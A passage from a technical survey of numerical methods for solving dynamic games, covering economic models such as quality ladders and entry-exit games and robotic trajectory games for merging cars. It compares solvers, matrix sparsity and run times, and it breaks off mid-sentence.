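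Treating firms as interchangeable removes most of these states. It requires all firms to follow the same strategy, and each firm to care only about how many rivals are at each level, not which ones. The states (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1) then describe the same market with the names swapped, and a solver needs to store only the one whose levels are in ascending order. The number of ordered lists is

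(N + L − 1)! / (N!(L − 1)!).

For eight firms and 18 levels, this is 25!/(8! × 17!) = 1,081,575, about a ten-thousandth of the original number. A ninth firm multiplies the count by 26/9, or about 2.9, instead of 18. With eight values and eight investments per state, the problem still has 17.3 million unknowns. The solver also cannot find any equilibrium in which identical firms behave differently.

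### One change at a time

Valuing each state is also difficult, because a firm has to average over all the states that could follow it. If each of N firms can move to K levels and the firms move independently, there are Kᴺ combinations. On the quality ladder K is 3 (up, down or stay), so the sum has 3⁸ = 6,561 terms in an eight-firm market and 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969 in a 14-firm market. Economists call this the curse of dimensionality in expectations. Treating firms as interchangeable merges some of these terms but leaves the sum very long.

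Doraszelski and Judd avoid the long sum by letting time run continuously. Changes then arrive at random moments, at rates that depend on the firms' investments. Suppose two firms each lose a level at a rate of 0.7 per unit of time. Within an interval of 0.01, each has a chance of about 0.7% of losing one, and the chance that both do is about 0.005%. Halving the interval halves the first chance but quarters the second. As the interval shrinks to nothing, simultaneous changes drop out of the equations, and firm i's value satisfies

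ρVᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) + Σⱼ Σₛ′ hⱼ(s,s′)[Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)].

Here ρ is the discount rate, πᵢ(s) is firm i's profit per unit of time, net of investment, and hⱼ(s,s′) is the rate at which firm j moves the market from s to s′. The sum has K − 1 terms per firm, because staying in the same state no longer counts as an event. The total is (K − 1)N terms, or 16 for eight firms and 28 for 14.

Continuous time shortens the sum only if most changes affect one firm at a time. If any group of firms could jump together, the continuous-time sum would be as long as the discrete-time one. A shock that hits the whole industry at once adds only one event to the continuous-time sum, whereas in discrete time a shock that either happens or doesn't doubles the number of terms.

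Doraszelski and Judd solved both versions with nearly the same algorithm. It goes through the states one at a time, updates every firm's value and investment in that state while holding the rest fixed, and uses the new numbers immediately. The times below are for nine quality levels and β = 0.925, on a 1.6 GHz laptop.

| Firms | States | Terms, discrete | Terms, continuous | Time, discrete | Time, continuous |
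|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 165 | 27 | 6 | 0.09 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 6 | 3,003 | 729 | 12 | 39 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 9 | 24,310 | 19,683 | 18 | 2.8 hours | 48 seconds |
| 12 | 125,970 | 531,441 | 24 | 17 days | 6 minutes |
| 14 | 319,770 | 4,782,969 | 28 | 417 days | 20 minutes |

The 417 days for the 14-firm discrete-time game is an estimate. Doraszelski and Judd measured one pass through the states at 84 hours and multiplied by 119 passes, roughly the number smaller games had needed. A pass in continuous time took 2.93 seconds. A newer computer would shorten both times, but the ratio between them comes mainly from the number of terms in the sums.

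Part of the continuous-time program's speed comes from storing, for each state, the memory addresses of the states that can follow it. This made the program 20% to 50% faster, and it is practical only because few states can follow each one. A sparse matrix stores the same information as the positions of its non-zero entries.

Continuous time needs more passes than discrete time. With fixed strategies, each pass in discrete time multiplies the error by at most the discount factor β. In continuous time the factor is h/(ρ + h), where ρ is the discount rate and h is the total rate of change in the market. A discount factor of 0.925 corresponds to ρ = 0.078, so if 12 firms each change level about once per unit of time, the factor is 12/12.078, or 0.994. In the tests with 12 firms, the continuous-time algorithm needed 412 passes to come within 0.0001 of the solution. The extra passes cancel about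 70% of the saving per pass, which is a small loss next to a factor of 100,000.

Neither version is certain to converge, because the firms' strategies change along with the values. Both always converged on the quality ladder model, but Doraszelski and Judd report that they fail about equally often in other models.

They also found that a common stopping rule, which ends the computation when a pass changes the numbers by less than some tolerance, can leave a much larger error. If each pass multiplies the error by θ, the remaining error can be as large as the last change divided by 1 − θ. With 12 firms and β = 0.995, stopping at a change of 0.0001 left an error of 0.116, over a thousand times the tolerance. Estimating θ from earlier passes and stopping only when the change fell below 0.0001 × (1 − θ) reduced the error to 0.00007.

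### A different game

The continuous-time model is a different game from the discrete-time one, and its equilibrium can differ greatly. In the two-firm version with 18 levels, a firm at level 1 facing a rival at level 9 has a value of 0.43 in discrete time and 16.44 in continuous time. In discrete time the firm can climb at most one level per period, and β = 0.925 implies a period of almost four years if firms can borrow at 2% a year. In continuous time it can climb several levels in those four years. Leaders are therefore less secure in continuous time, where a firm at level 6 with a rival at level 1 has a value of only 169, compared with 273 in discrete time.

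Whether discrete or continuous time fits better depends on the industry. In discrete time, two firms can expand at the same time and end up with excess capacity, whereas in continuous time one succeeds first and the other can stop investing. Discrete time more easily describes car makers, which launch new models at about the same time each year, while continuous time is a better fit for plants that open and close throughout the year. Doraszelski and Judd also warn against estimating a model's parameters in discrete time and then using them in a continuous-time version of the model, because the equilibria of discrete games with shorter and shorter periods need not approach those of the continuous game.

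Economists had hoped that continuous time would also reduce the number of equilibria, since firms no longer move simultaneously. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (Blevins and Jeong, October 2026) tested this on a market that two firms can enter and leave. Each firm gets chances to switch at random moments, at an average rate of λ, and private random shocks affect its choice. The game has only four states, so its equilibrium conditions are eight equations. Blevins and Jeong drew 100 million sets of parameters and ran Newton's method on each from at least 5,000 starting points. The search took 37.9 hours on 48 processor cores, or about 13 microseconds of processor time per run.

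The search found a single equilibrium in 96.69% of cases and three in nearly all the others, but it covered many implausible markets. There are several equilibria in 16% of the cases where one firm can make a profit but two can't, the discount rate is at most 5%, and λ is at least 0.1. In one case with several equilibria, a monopolist earns 2 per unit of time, two competing firms each lose 2, entry costs 2, and leaving pays 1.

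Usually two of the three equilibria are mirror images, with one firm in the market most of the time and the other mostly out. Repeatedly updating the values from a nearby guess leads to these equilibria. The third treats both firms alike and is almost always unstable, so the same updating moves away from it. A solver that treats the firms as interchangeable can find only this one. Assuming symmetry to make a large model manageable can therefore exclude the outcomes that firms are more likely to reach. The study doesn't show how often this happens in games with thousands of states, and even in the study's own games, "unique" means only that the search found one equilibrium.

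Blevins and Jeong also prove that the equilibrium is unique if firms discount the future heavily enough. For two firms with the usual distribution of shocks, the condition is

ρ > √(λ(U + λΨ)/2),

where U is the range of a firm's profits across states and Ψ is the range of its switching payoffs. If λ = 1, a monopolist earns 2, each competitor earns 1, entry costs 2 and leaving pays 1, then U = 2 and Ψ = 3. The discount rate would have to exceed 1.58, or 158% per unit of time. The condition covers only 1% of the cases in which the search found one equilibrium.

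A second condition ensures a unique equilibrium for any discount rate, so it covers patient firms too. It requires that a firm recover its whole entry cost when it leaves and that competition lower a firm's profit by less than 3.68λ.

### Sparse Jacobians in economic models

Updating the states one at a time doesn't require a Jacobian, but it tends to miss unstable equilibria. Homotopy methods can find these equilibria, but they need the Jacobian of the whole system at each step along the path. Borkovsky and colleagues recommend homotopy methods especially for games with several equilibria.

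For the quality ladder with five firms and 18 levels, that Jacobian would have 263,340 rows and take about 555 gigabytes to store in full, but most of its entries are zero. The equation for a firm's value contains at most five investments and 3⁵ = 243 of that firm's values in discrete time, or five investments and 11 values in continuous time. The matrix therefore has at most 65 million non-zero entries in discrete time (0.09%) and 4.2 million in continuous time (0.006%). Doraszelski and Judd do not give these counts, which follow from the model's equations, but they do point out that any solver gains from the shorter continuous-time equations.

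Fill-in removes much of this advantage. The states form a five-dimensional grid, and cutting such a grid in half means removing thousands of states. By the argument used for the terrain game, factorising the matrix would take on the order of 10¹³ operations, or about 17 minutes at ten billion operations a second. In the continuous-time model, one pass through all the states took about 0.07 seconds on the old laptop. Doraszelski and Judd consider Newton's method impractical for very large models.

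Economists also solve these systems when they estimate a model from data. They take records of when firms entered and left many markets, and look for the profit and cost parameters that make those records most likely, assuming the firms were playing an equilibrium. The direct approach solves the game again for every trial set of parameters. Dearing and Blevins instead take one Newton-like step towards the equilibrium each time they update the parameters. When profits are linear in the parameters, the researcher only has to solve a few linear systems with the same Jacobian and then run a fit much like an ordinary regression.

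In this Jacobian, the unknowns are the values of each action to each firm in each state. A rival's action values in some state determine how the rival behaves in that state and nowhere else. They therefore enter a firm's equations for that state only. The firm's own values can enter its equations for every state, because it may get to any of them later. Fukasawa (2024), in *Jacobian-free Efficient Pseudo-Likelihood (EPL) Algorithm*, gives the resulting counts. The full matrix has S²N²A² entries, and a program that leaves out the known zeros stores

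S²NA² + S(N² − N)A².

In the standard test, each of five firms is either in or out of a market with five possible sizes, so S = 5 × 2⁵ = 160 and A = 2. The full matrix has 1,600² = 2,560,000 entries. Leaving out some of the zeros reduces this to 512,000 + 12,800 = 524,800, or 20.5%. About half of the remaining entries are also zero, because a firm that enters can't be outside the market in the next period.

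Leaving out the zeros that Fukasawa counts saves roughly a factor of N, which is modest compared with the growth in S. With ten firms there would be 5,120 states, and the matrix would take 84 gigabytes with those zeros and about 13 gigabytes without them.

Fukasawa's own method stores no Jacobian at all. It uses a Krylov method and approximates the product of the Jacobian J with any vector v as

Jv ≈ [G(Y + εv) − G(Y − εv)] / 2ε,

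where G(Y) = 0 are the equilibrium equations and ε is a small number. Each product takes two evaluations of the equations, and the researcher never has to derive or program their derivatives, which is a common source of mistakes.

| Method | Average time per data set |
|---|---|
| Programmed Jacobian, factorisation | 0.66 seconds |
| Programmed Jacobian, Krylov method | 0.49 seconds |
| No Jacobian, Krylov method | 5.06 seconds |

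These averages come from 100 simulated data sets for the five-firm game. All three methods converged every time, and their estimates typically differed by about a millionth. When the Jacobian was available, the Krylov method was faster than factorisation, so factorisation is not always the better choice, even for a system with only 1,600 unknowns. The method without the Jacobian took about ten times as long as the Krylov method with it. Fukasawa also compared the new method with solving the whole game for every trial set of parameters, again without a programmed Jacobian. Solving the whole game each time took 41 seconds, against 2.2 for the new method, but this comparison used only three data sets.

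The game is too small to need the method's memory savings. The method is useful here because it lets a researcher try out a complicated model before programming its derivatives.

### Solving the last states first

In some games, play can't return to a state it has left, for example when firms adopt new technologies permanently or extract ore from a mine. If play can move from state s to state s′ but never back, the equilibrium in s′ doesn't depend on what happens in s. One can therefore start by solving the states where play ends, insert their values into the equations for the states just before them, and work backwards. Ordering the states this way makes the Jacobian block triangular, with zeros on one side of the diagonal blocks.

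Judd and Schmedders, in *Finding All Solutions to Dynamic Stochastic Games*, split systems of polynomial equations, many with over a million equations, into sequences of systems with 100 to 1,000 equations each, which they solve with homotopy methods. Dense factorisation of 1,000 systems of 1,000 equations takes a millionth of the work needed for one system of a million. The smaller systems are also small enough to search for all their solutions, using homotopies designed for polynomial systems.

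The terrain game has this structure because agents never put objects back, so its states fall into four groups according to which objects are left. Prasad and Bhatnagar solved for all 9,632 variables together. Working backwards would mean solving two systems of 3,330 variables and then one of 2,968, besides the trivial terminal state. Dense factorisation of these three systems would take about a ninth of the work of factorising the full system. The groups don't split any further, because agents can walk back and forth while the objects stay where they are.

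Decomposition makes each piece easier to solve, but it can reveal a huge number of equilibria. If a late group has three equilibria, the groups before it have to be solved three times, once for each set of later values. If each of 18 successive groups has three equilibria for every set of later values, the whole game has 3¹⁸, or about 387 million. Blevins and Jeong cite a 2016 study by Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning that found hundreds of millions of equilibria in models of price competition where part of the state can only move forward.

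The quality ladder can't be split in this way because products lose quality as well as gain it, so play can return to any state. If products never lost quality, a solver could treat the states one by one, starting from the highest quality levels.

### Approximations for many firms

When even the reduced problem is too large, economists limit what the firms in the model know. In *Oblivious Equilibrium*, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2005) let each firm see only its own state and the long-run average state of the industry. If a firm has 18 possible states, its strategy then covers 18 cases, however many rivals it has.

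This works if changes in individual firms' levels cancel out. If each of 100 firms is independently at a high level half the time, the share at that level typically differs from one half by about five percentage points. With 10,000 firms it differs by about half a percentage point, and a firm loses little by ignoring the difference. But if one firm has 40% of the market, its rivals would do much better by tracking that firm's level.

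Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, study a version with infinitely many firms and give conditions under which its equilibria come close to exact ones as the number of firms grows. In essence, firms must gain less and less from getting further ahead, so that none becomes dominant. The quality ladder meets this condition if each improvement adds less profit than the last. If experience lowers costs at an increasing rate, the condition fails, and the approximate equilibrium may be far from any exact one or may not exist. The firms' shocks must also be independent, because a shock to the whole industry would move the average itself. The theorem concerns the limit and gives no error for, say, 20 firms, but Weintraub and colleagues do derive an error bound for a given number of firms.

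Another approach keeps the original game but computes strategies only for states that come up often. An algorithm that Pakes and McGuire proposed in 2001 simulates the industry and learns the values of the states it visits. With ten firms, it would need to consider only 0.4% of the states, and they projected that it would be 250 times as fast as their original method. However, the states it skips can matter later. A change in competition policy, for instance, may start the industry from a state that never arose under the old rules.

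*Approximation Methods for Large Dynamic Stochastic Games* (Courthoud, 2021) compares seven such methods on a quality ladder with three to nine firms, where an exact solution was available as a benchmark. It also tests a crude baseline that values a state as if today's profits would last forever.

Only two methods estimated the firms' values more accurately than this baseline. One was a form of the learning method, and the other was Courthoud's new proposal, in which firms move one after another without knowing the order. Courthoud's proposal also came closest to the exact investment and exit decisions, followed at some distance by the learning method and the oblivious equilibrium. The baseline approximated these decisions poorly. The oblivious equilibrium was orders of magnitude faster than every other method except the baseline.

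Methods that solve a random sample of states and interpolate the rest did worst overall. They were slow, and their errors varied widely from run to run, although more careful tuning might improve them. Continuous time was among the least accurate methods when Courthoud varied the number of quality levels. However, accuracy here means how closely a method reproduces the discrete-time game, and Courthoud notes that a continuous-time model need not be used as an approximation to that game.

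Courthoud's errors measure the average distance from the exact equilibrium, weighted toward common states, but not how much a firm could gain by deviating. They also can't be used to judge the methods with 50 firms, because nobody has an exact solution to compare them with. The winning method may also scale badly. By Courthoud's formula, a firm in a game with N firms has to average over 4(N − 1)! possibilities, compared with 4ᴺ⁻¹ in the original game. The first number is larger from eight firms onwards, so the program's speed suggests that it doesn't go through every order of play.

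Höfer, Laurière and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Schemes for Markov Perfect Equilibria*, keep the exact equilibrium as their goal but solve for it indirectly. They study continuous-time games with interchangeable players and a fixed end date. If a player faces N others and everyone can be in one of d conditions, the equilibrium satisfies

d(N + d − 1)! / (N!(d − 1)!)

linked differential equations. For two conditions and 500 others that is only 1,002, but for ten conditions and 50 others it is about 126 billion.

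Their scheme starts with a guess at how the others will behave, computes one player's best reply, and uses that reply as the next guess for everyone. A variant moves only part of the way towards the reply. In most games this can cycle without converging, as it does in the keep-or-send game. Here it always converges to the unique equilibrium, provided that the cost of a player's effort is strongly convex, meaning that it rises ever more steeply. The result depends on the game having an end date, which fixes the final values, from which the equations determine all earlier ones. It therefore doesn't carry over to the open-ended games that economists usually study.

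Höfer and colleagues also prove that if every best reply is accurate to within a small ε, the strategies eventually become an approximate equilibrium, in which a player can gain at most a constant times ε by changing strategy. They don't calculate the constant, which may grow with the number of players.

In one of two tests with about 500 players, each player prefers to be in the same condition as the majority, so behaviour should change abruptly when the others are evenly split. A standard solver applied directly to the linked equations put this change in the wrong place, while the iterative scheme put it at the even split after twelve rounds. The other test covered a shorter time span, and both methods gave the same answer.

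The version used in these tests is more stable than the direct approach, but computing a best reply still takes one equation for every combination of a player's own condition and the distribution of the others. A second version avoids the full set of equations by representing strategies as neural networks and training them on simulated play. Höfer and colleagues used it for a game with 24 computers, each either protected or unprotected and either infected or healthy. They justify it by saying that the number of equations is of order 3ᴺ, which for N = 24 would be hundreds of billions, but their own formula gives only about 10,000. The exact equations may still have been solvable for a game of that size.

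## Games between robots, and solvers that run on parallel hardware

A car merging into traffic needs a new equilibrium several times a second, while economists can wait minutes or hours for one. Roboticists model the merge as a trajectory game. Each player plans its movements over a short horizon of T time steps to minimize an objective that depends on things like speed, lane and effort. The players also share constraints, such as not colliding. They carry out the first part of their plans, observe where everyone has gone, and solve the game again from there.

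Positions and speeds vary continuously in these games, and equations of motion determine each next state with no randomness. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026) describes each car by four state variables and two controls at each of 20 steps. N cars then have 120N decision variables and 80N equations of motion. Two circles represent each car, so every pair of cars adds four collision constraints per step, for a total of 40N(N − 1). Eight cars have 960 variables, 640 equations of motion and 2,240 collision constraints.

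The number of variables therefore grows with the number of players times the number of time steps, and the number of collision constraints grows with the number of pairs of players. A finite-state version would be far larger. With ten levels for each of a car's four state variables, one car would have 10,000 states and eight cars would have 10³² joint states.

Trajectory games stay small because their solution covers only one path from the current positions. This solution is an open-loop equilibrium, in which each player commits to a sequence of moves, whereas a stationary strategy gives an action for every state. When a car evaluates cutting in front of another, it treats the other car's path as fixed, although that driver would probably brake. Solving the game again at each step lets players react to what the others have done, but their plans still don't anticipate those reactions.

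The counts above also assume that the players know one another's goals. In *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, Schweppe and Schmuck (2025) let a robot consider several possible intentions for each of the other players. The robot then needs a separate set of trajectories for every combination of intentions, so three other cars with two possible intentions each require 2³ = 8 sets. The robot's own moves must be the same in every set until it expects to know which combination is right. Schweppe and Schmuck merge intentions that lead to the same behaviour, but in the worst case the problem again grows exponentially with the number of players.

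### Equilibria with shared constraints

In a trajectory game, the paths open to one car depend on the paths of the others, whereas a player's available actions in a stochastic game don't depend on what the others choose in that round. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a set of plans that satisfies all the constraints and in which no player can do better by switching to another plan that also satisfies them. Most solvers look only for a local equilibrium, in which no player can do better by making a small change that still satisfies the constraints.

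Such games often have infinitely many equilibria. In an example from Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints*, two players choose numbers x and y with x + y ≤ 1. Player 1's cost is (x − 1)² and player 2's is (y − ½)². Every point on the line x + y = 1 with x between ½ and 1 is an equilibrium, because neither player can get closer to their target without breaking the constraint. The first-order conditions are

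2(x − 1) + σ₁ = 0, 2(y − ½) + σ₂ = 0, x + y = 1,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' multipliers for the shared constraint. These are three equations in four unknowns. Most solvers add the condition σ₁ = σ₂, which gives x = ¾ and y = ¼. The result is a normalised, or variational, equilibrium.

The extra condition also affects whether the Jacobian has an inverse. If each player keeps a separate multiplier, the system contains the equation x + y = 1 twice, once for each player, so the Jacobian has two identical rows and no inverse. Zhang and Tsiotras write their system with separate multipliers, but their proof of fast convergence assumes an invertible Jacobian, so the proof as written doesn't cover an equilibrium in which two cars are as close as the constraints allow. Using one shared multiplier per constraint removes the repeated rows.

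Equal multipliers act as a rule for who gives way, and the rule can produce odd behaviour. Pustilnik and Borrelli describe a race in which car 3's objective is to hold back car 2, which is behind it in the same lane and can't pass. If car 3 stays at its starting position of 0.75, it blocks car 2 there without effort. With equal multipliers, both cars instead end at 1.125, so car 3 spends effort letting car 2 advance. This is still an equilibrium, because once car 2 plans to reach 1.125, car 3 can't stop short of it. Any shared end point from 0.75 to 1.5 is an equilibrium, although Pustilnik and Borrelli give 1.125 as the upper limit.

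To reach the others, they scale the shared multiplier by a different positive factor for each player. The system stays the same size, so existing solvers can handle it. As car 3's factor shrinks towards zero, car 3 comes as close as desired to blocking car 2 completely.

### A matrix that is non-zero only near the diagonal

The first-order conditions of a trajectory game link only neighbouring time steps. Let xₖ be the players' states at step k, uₖ their controls, λₖ the multipliers of the equations of motion, and μₖ those of the collision constraints h(xₖ) ≤ 0. If each player differentiates their own cost J with respect to their own variables, the conditions are

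| Condition | Equation | Steps involved |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | f(xₖ,uₖ) − xₖ₊₁ = 0 | k and k + 1 |
| Best controls | ∇ᵤJₖ + (∂f/∂u)ᵀλₖ = 0 | k |
| Best states | ∇ₓJₖ + (∂f/∂x)ᵀλₖ − λₖ₋₁ + (∂h/∂x)ᵀμₖ = 0 | k − 1 and k |
| Active collision constraints | h(xₖ) = 0 | k |

If the solver orders the unknowns by time step, the Jacobian consists of square blocks on the diagonal and next to it, with zeros everywhere else. For four steps it looks like this:

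```
D1  U1  0   0
L2  D2  U2  0
0   L3  D3  U3
0   0   L4  D4
```

Eliminating the first block changes only the second, which becomes D₂ − L₂D₁⁻¹U₁. Eliminating the second changes only the third, and so on, so all the fill-in stays in the band. With b unknowns per step, each elimination takes at most about 14b³/3 operations, so the total is linear in T and cubic in b. A dense factorisation would take 2(Tb)³/3 operations.

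For four of Zhang and Tsiotras's cars, b is 40, plus one multiplier for each active shared collision constraint. Without these multipliers, the banded factorisation takes at most 6 million operations for 20 steps, compared with 340 million for a dense one, and its work grows linearly with the horizon and with the cube of the number of cars, N. If the collision constraints between all pairs of cars were active at once, b would grow with the square of N and the work with its sixth power, but in traffic a car is usually close to only a few others.

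Removing one time step splits the problem into the parts before and after it. The terrain game cannot be split by removing such a small part, so factorisation adds far more nonzero entries to its matrix.

### Detecting and avoiding saddle points

Two solvers from 2020 are the usual benchmarks. iLQGames repeatedly approximates the game by one with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, solves that approximation backwards in time, and simulates the result forwards. ALGAMES applies Newton's method to the joint first-order conditions and uses their sparsity. Both stop at points that satisfy first-order conditions, which may be saddle points from which some player could still improve.

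Zhang and Tsiotras's Newton solver adds a test for this. For each player it builds the matrix

```
H  Aᵀ
A  0
```

where H holds the second derivatives of the player's Lagrangian (the cost plus the multipliers times the constraints) and A the gradients of the active constraints. Suppose the player has d variables and t active constraints with independent gradients and positive inequality multipliers. If the matrix has d positive eigenvalues and t negative ones, the plan is a strict local minimum for that player. The signs of the pivots in an LDLᵀ factorisation give the same counts, so the solver never has to compute the eigenvalues.

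For example, suppose a player's cost is x² − y². If the constraint is y = 0, the pivots are 2, −2 and ½. Two are positive and one is negative, so the point x = y = 0 passes. This is correct because the cost along the constraint is x², which has its minimum at that point. If the constraint is x = 0 instead, the pivots are 2, −2 and −½. Only one is positive, so the same point fails. The cost along this constraint is −y², which has its maximum there.

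When a player's matrix fails the test during the search, the solver adds a number ε to the diagonal of H. It finds nearly the smallest ε that works by repeated halving, reusing the same elimination order in each trial. Many solvers instead multiply ε by ten until the test succeeds. This can make ε almost ten times larger than necessary, which leads to short steps like those of gradient descent.

The correction also pushes the solver away from saddle points. Near a saddle with curvature ν < 0 in some direction, a corrected step multiplies the distance from the saddle in that direction by 1 − ν/(ν + ε). With ν = −1 and ε = 1.5, the distance triples. Zhang and Tsiotras prove this only for games in which the players affect one another weakly enough.

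The tests covered a highway merge and an intersection with two to eight cars, using 100 random starts per size and a single thread of a 4.2 GHz Intel i7-7700K. The solver was faster than ALGAMES and iLQGames at every size, though the paper gives the times only in a chart. The comparison with iLQGames is loose because that solver penalised collisions instead of forbidding them.

In the merge, the correction raised the share of solutions that passed the test. With up to ten starting points per game, the share reached 100% for two to seven cars and 98% for eight. These percentages leave out runs that never reached a first-order point.

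### Run times in other tests

PATH, the general complementarity solver that often failed on random stochastic games, is also the standard tool for trajectory games. Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *MixedComplementarityProblems.jl*, compared it with a new open-source interior-point solver on 1,024 lane-change games between two cars. PATH failed on 28 of them, while the new solver failed on none and took about a fiftieth of the time. Part of this gain came from the factorisation routine. The new solver took 5.5 milliseconds per game with a standard sparse routine and 0.9 milliseconds with one that reuses the pivot order from earlier Newton steps.

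Schweppe and Schmuck replace constraints with penalties, which eliminates the multipliers and shrinks the problem. The resulting paths differ slightly from those of the reference solver. On a merge with three cars and 30 steps, their solver took 39 milliseconds, while the others compared took between 0.4 and 1 second. At ten steps it took 3 milliseconds, so tripling the horizon made it 13 times slower. The total time evidently need not grow linearly with the horizon, even when the factorisation time does.

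*NashOpt* (Bemporad, 2026) presents a Python library that can turn games with quadratic costs and linear constraints into mixed-integer programmes, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each inequality is active. In one test, three players control a shared linear system, each trying to keep a different output on target. Finding an equilibrium took 4 to 66 milliseconds per time step, whereas minimising the players' total cost took 0.6 to 2.8 milliseconds.

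| Test | Processor | Players | Steps | Time per solution | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Tsiotras, miniature race cars | not stated | 4 | 20 | typically under 130 ms | not stated |
| Schweppe and Schmuck, merge | not stated | 3 | 30 | 39 ms | not stated |
| Fridovich-Keil, lane change | AMD Ryzen 9 7950X | 2 | 10 | 0.9 ms | 0 of 1,024 |
| PATH, same lane change | AMD Ryzen 9 7950X | 2 | 10 | 45 ms | 28 of 1,024 |
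| Bemporad, shared control | Apple M4 Max | 3 | 10 | 4–66 ms | not stated |

Each plan takes 130 milliseconds, so the race cars can replan almost eight times a second. A separate controller runs 100 times a second to keep each car on its path. Schweppe and Schmuck also ran their solver 20 times a second on a wheeled robot.

Bemporad also measured how computing time changes with the number of players. In one problem, the time grew roughly linearly up to about 40 players, but each player interacts with only one partner. In random games with two variables per player and twice as many shared constraints as players, the mixed-integer method was about a hundred times as fast as a general least-squares method. This advantage shrank as the number of shared constraints grew, because each one adds a yes-or-no variable. With five players and up to 300 constraints, the mixed-integer method slowed down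 more than a method that alternates between the players.

Several of these driving tests are easier than they look. In Zhang and Tsiotras's intersection, each car's cost depends only on its own movements, so ordinary optimisation can find an equilibrium by minimising the sum of all the costs under the same constraints. When that sum is at a minimum, no car can lower its own cost alone, because doing so would also lower the sum.

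The lane-change game has the same form, as Fridovich-Keil describes it. The merge game adds a term for the other cars' progress, but the term as printed contains only positions that the car doesn't control, so it doesn't affect the car's choice. These tests show that solvers can handle collision constraints quickly. They provide less evidence about games like keep-or-send, where no single function captures what all the players want.

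### Measuring progress when costs conflict

Diao, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *A sequential linear complementarity problem method for generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, give a small game that does have this difficulty. Player 1 chooses x at a cost of ½x² + xy, and player 2 chooses y at a cost of ½y² + 2xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both costs are zero. At x = 1 and y = −1.5, the costs are lower, at −1 and −1.875, so a solver that starts there and must lower both costs at every step can never reach the equilibrium.

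Their method instead measures how far a point is from satisfying the first-order conditions. Like PATH, it solves a linear approximation of the conditions at each step, then moves towards that solution until the measure falls enough. They prove convergence under an assumption that limits how the players' costs and constraints can interact.

The method solved every problem in a standard test set within 30 minutes and was the fastest of four methods on about 85% of them. Diao and colleagues ran all four in MATLAB on a laptop-class Intel Ultra 7 155H. Almost half of the problems already had linear conditions, so the first approximation was exact, which favours this method. An older interior-point method was faster on the larger versions of a market model. On the largest, it took 0.89 seconds, compared with 2.98 for the newer method. The tests did not include robots or a comparison with PATH.

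### Games with ranked goals

Drivers often rank their goals in strict order. At an intersection, one driver may put reaching the destination above keeping to the speed limit, and another may do the reverse. *Breaking Exponential Complexity in Games of Ordered Preference* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player optimises a lower-ranked goal only among the plans that are best for the goals above it.

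The older approach writes down the first-order conditions for the most important goal and treats them as constraints on the next one. Each of these constraints needs a multiplier of its own, and the multipliers from earlier goals become extra variables. The system therefore more than doubles with each goal. With R goals, n decision variables, e equality constraints and q inequality constraints, each player contributes

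2^(R−1) × (n + e + Rq)

unknowns. Lee and colleagues require each goal to be stationary only with respect to the player's original decision variables and leave out the conditions on earlier multipliers. This reduces the number of unknowns per player to

(1 + R(R − 1)/2)n + Re + qR(R + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of R. Their test games have n = 10, e = 3 and q = 2. With six goals, the older system has 800 unknowns per player and the new one 220. With ten goals, the numbers would be 16,896 and 600.

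In games with four players, four goals each and quadratic costs, the new system cut the average solving time from the older system's 2.32 seconds to 0.32. The older system failed with five or six goals, while the new one took 0.60 and 1.19 seconds, respectively. When the costs were not quadratic, the new system took under two seconds on average with six goals.

The smaller system imposes weaker conditions than the older one. Lee and colleagues prove that the two have the same solutions when costs are convex and quadratic and constraints are linear, under some regularity conditions. In other games, the smaller system keeps every equilibrium but may add solutions that are not equilibria. In 100 random nonlinear games, the two systems gave nearly the same solutions. A test can confirm that a solution is a true equilibrium, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to carry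 out.

The new system also has more unknowns than equations, so the solver uses a pseudoinverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that aren't square. Forming the pseudoinverse explicitly, like forming an ordinary inverse, would lose much of the benefit of sparsity.

### Solving many games at once

A robot that is unsure where others are or what they want may have to solve hundreds of versions of the same game. The matrices for these versions have zeros in the same places, so a program can use one elimination order for all of them and factorise them in parallel.

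Fridovich-Keil timed both solvers on the 1,024 lane-change games. Solving the games one after another took PATH 46.4 seconds and the new solver 0.97 seconds, about 48 times as fast. Solving them together on 32 processor threads reduced the new solver's time to 0.44 seconds, about 105 times as fast as PATH. Most of the benefit from parallel threads came from the first four. In this test, the faster solver contributed much more than batching, which only about halved the time, although Fridovich-Keil credits batching with the decisive speed-up.

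The batch ran more slowly on a graphics processor (GPU), an Nvidia RTX 4090, than on the CPU. With 30 time steps, the GPU took 8.0 seconds and the CPU took 4.1. With 50 steps, the GPU took 16.3 seconds and the CPU took 12.7.

The GPU factorised the full batch faster than the ordinary processor in the longer games, by a factor of 1.3 at 50 steps. But some games finish early, and the ordinary processor then skips them, while the GPU routine keeps factorising the whole batch. Once only 32 games remained, the GPU was eight times slower per step. Fridovich-Keil suggests that regrouping the unfinished games before each factorisation might fix this. A bigger problem for long plans is that the solver solved only 92% of games with 30 steps and 57% with 50, even from a good starting guess.

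Batching could also help with games that have several equilibria or misleading stationary points. The batch would contain one game with many starting points, like the ten that Zhang and Tsiotras tried for each merge, instead of different versions of a game. The user could then discard the runs that fail and choose among the equilibria found by the rest.

### GPU results from optimisation and markets

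GPUs have done better on problems that aren't games. In Fridovich-Keil's tests on random quadratic programmes, which have only one decision maker, the GPU was about three times as fast as the CPU when the problem had 128 variables. The matrices in these problems are denser than those in trajectory games, so there is more regular arithmetic to run in parallel.

For very large problems, fill-in can make even a GPU factorisation too slow or too big for memory, and splitting one factorisation across several GPUs is hard. First-order methods avoid factorisation. They use only gradients and matrix-vector products, which run well in parallel.

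Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PDHCG*, apply such a method to markets where buyers with fixed budgets compete for one unit of each good. If xᵢⱼ is the amount of good j that buyer i currently wants and xᵢⱼ′ is the amount one round earlier, the price changes by

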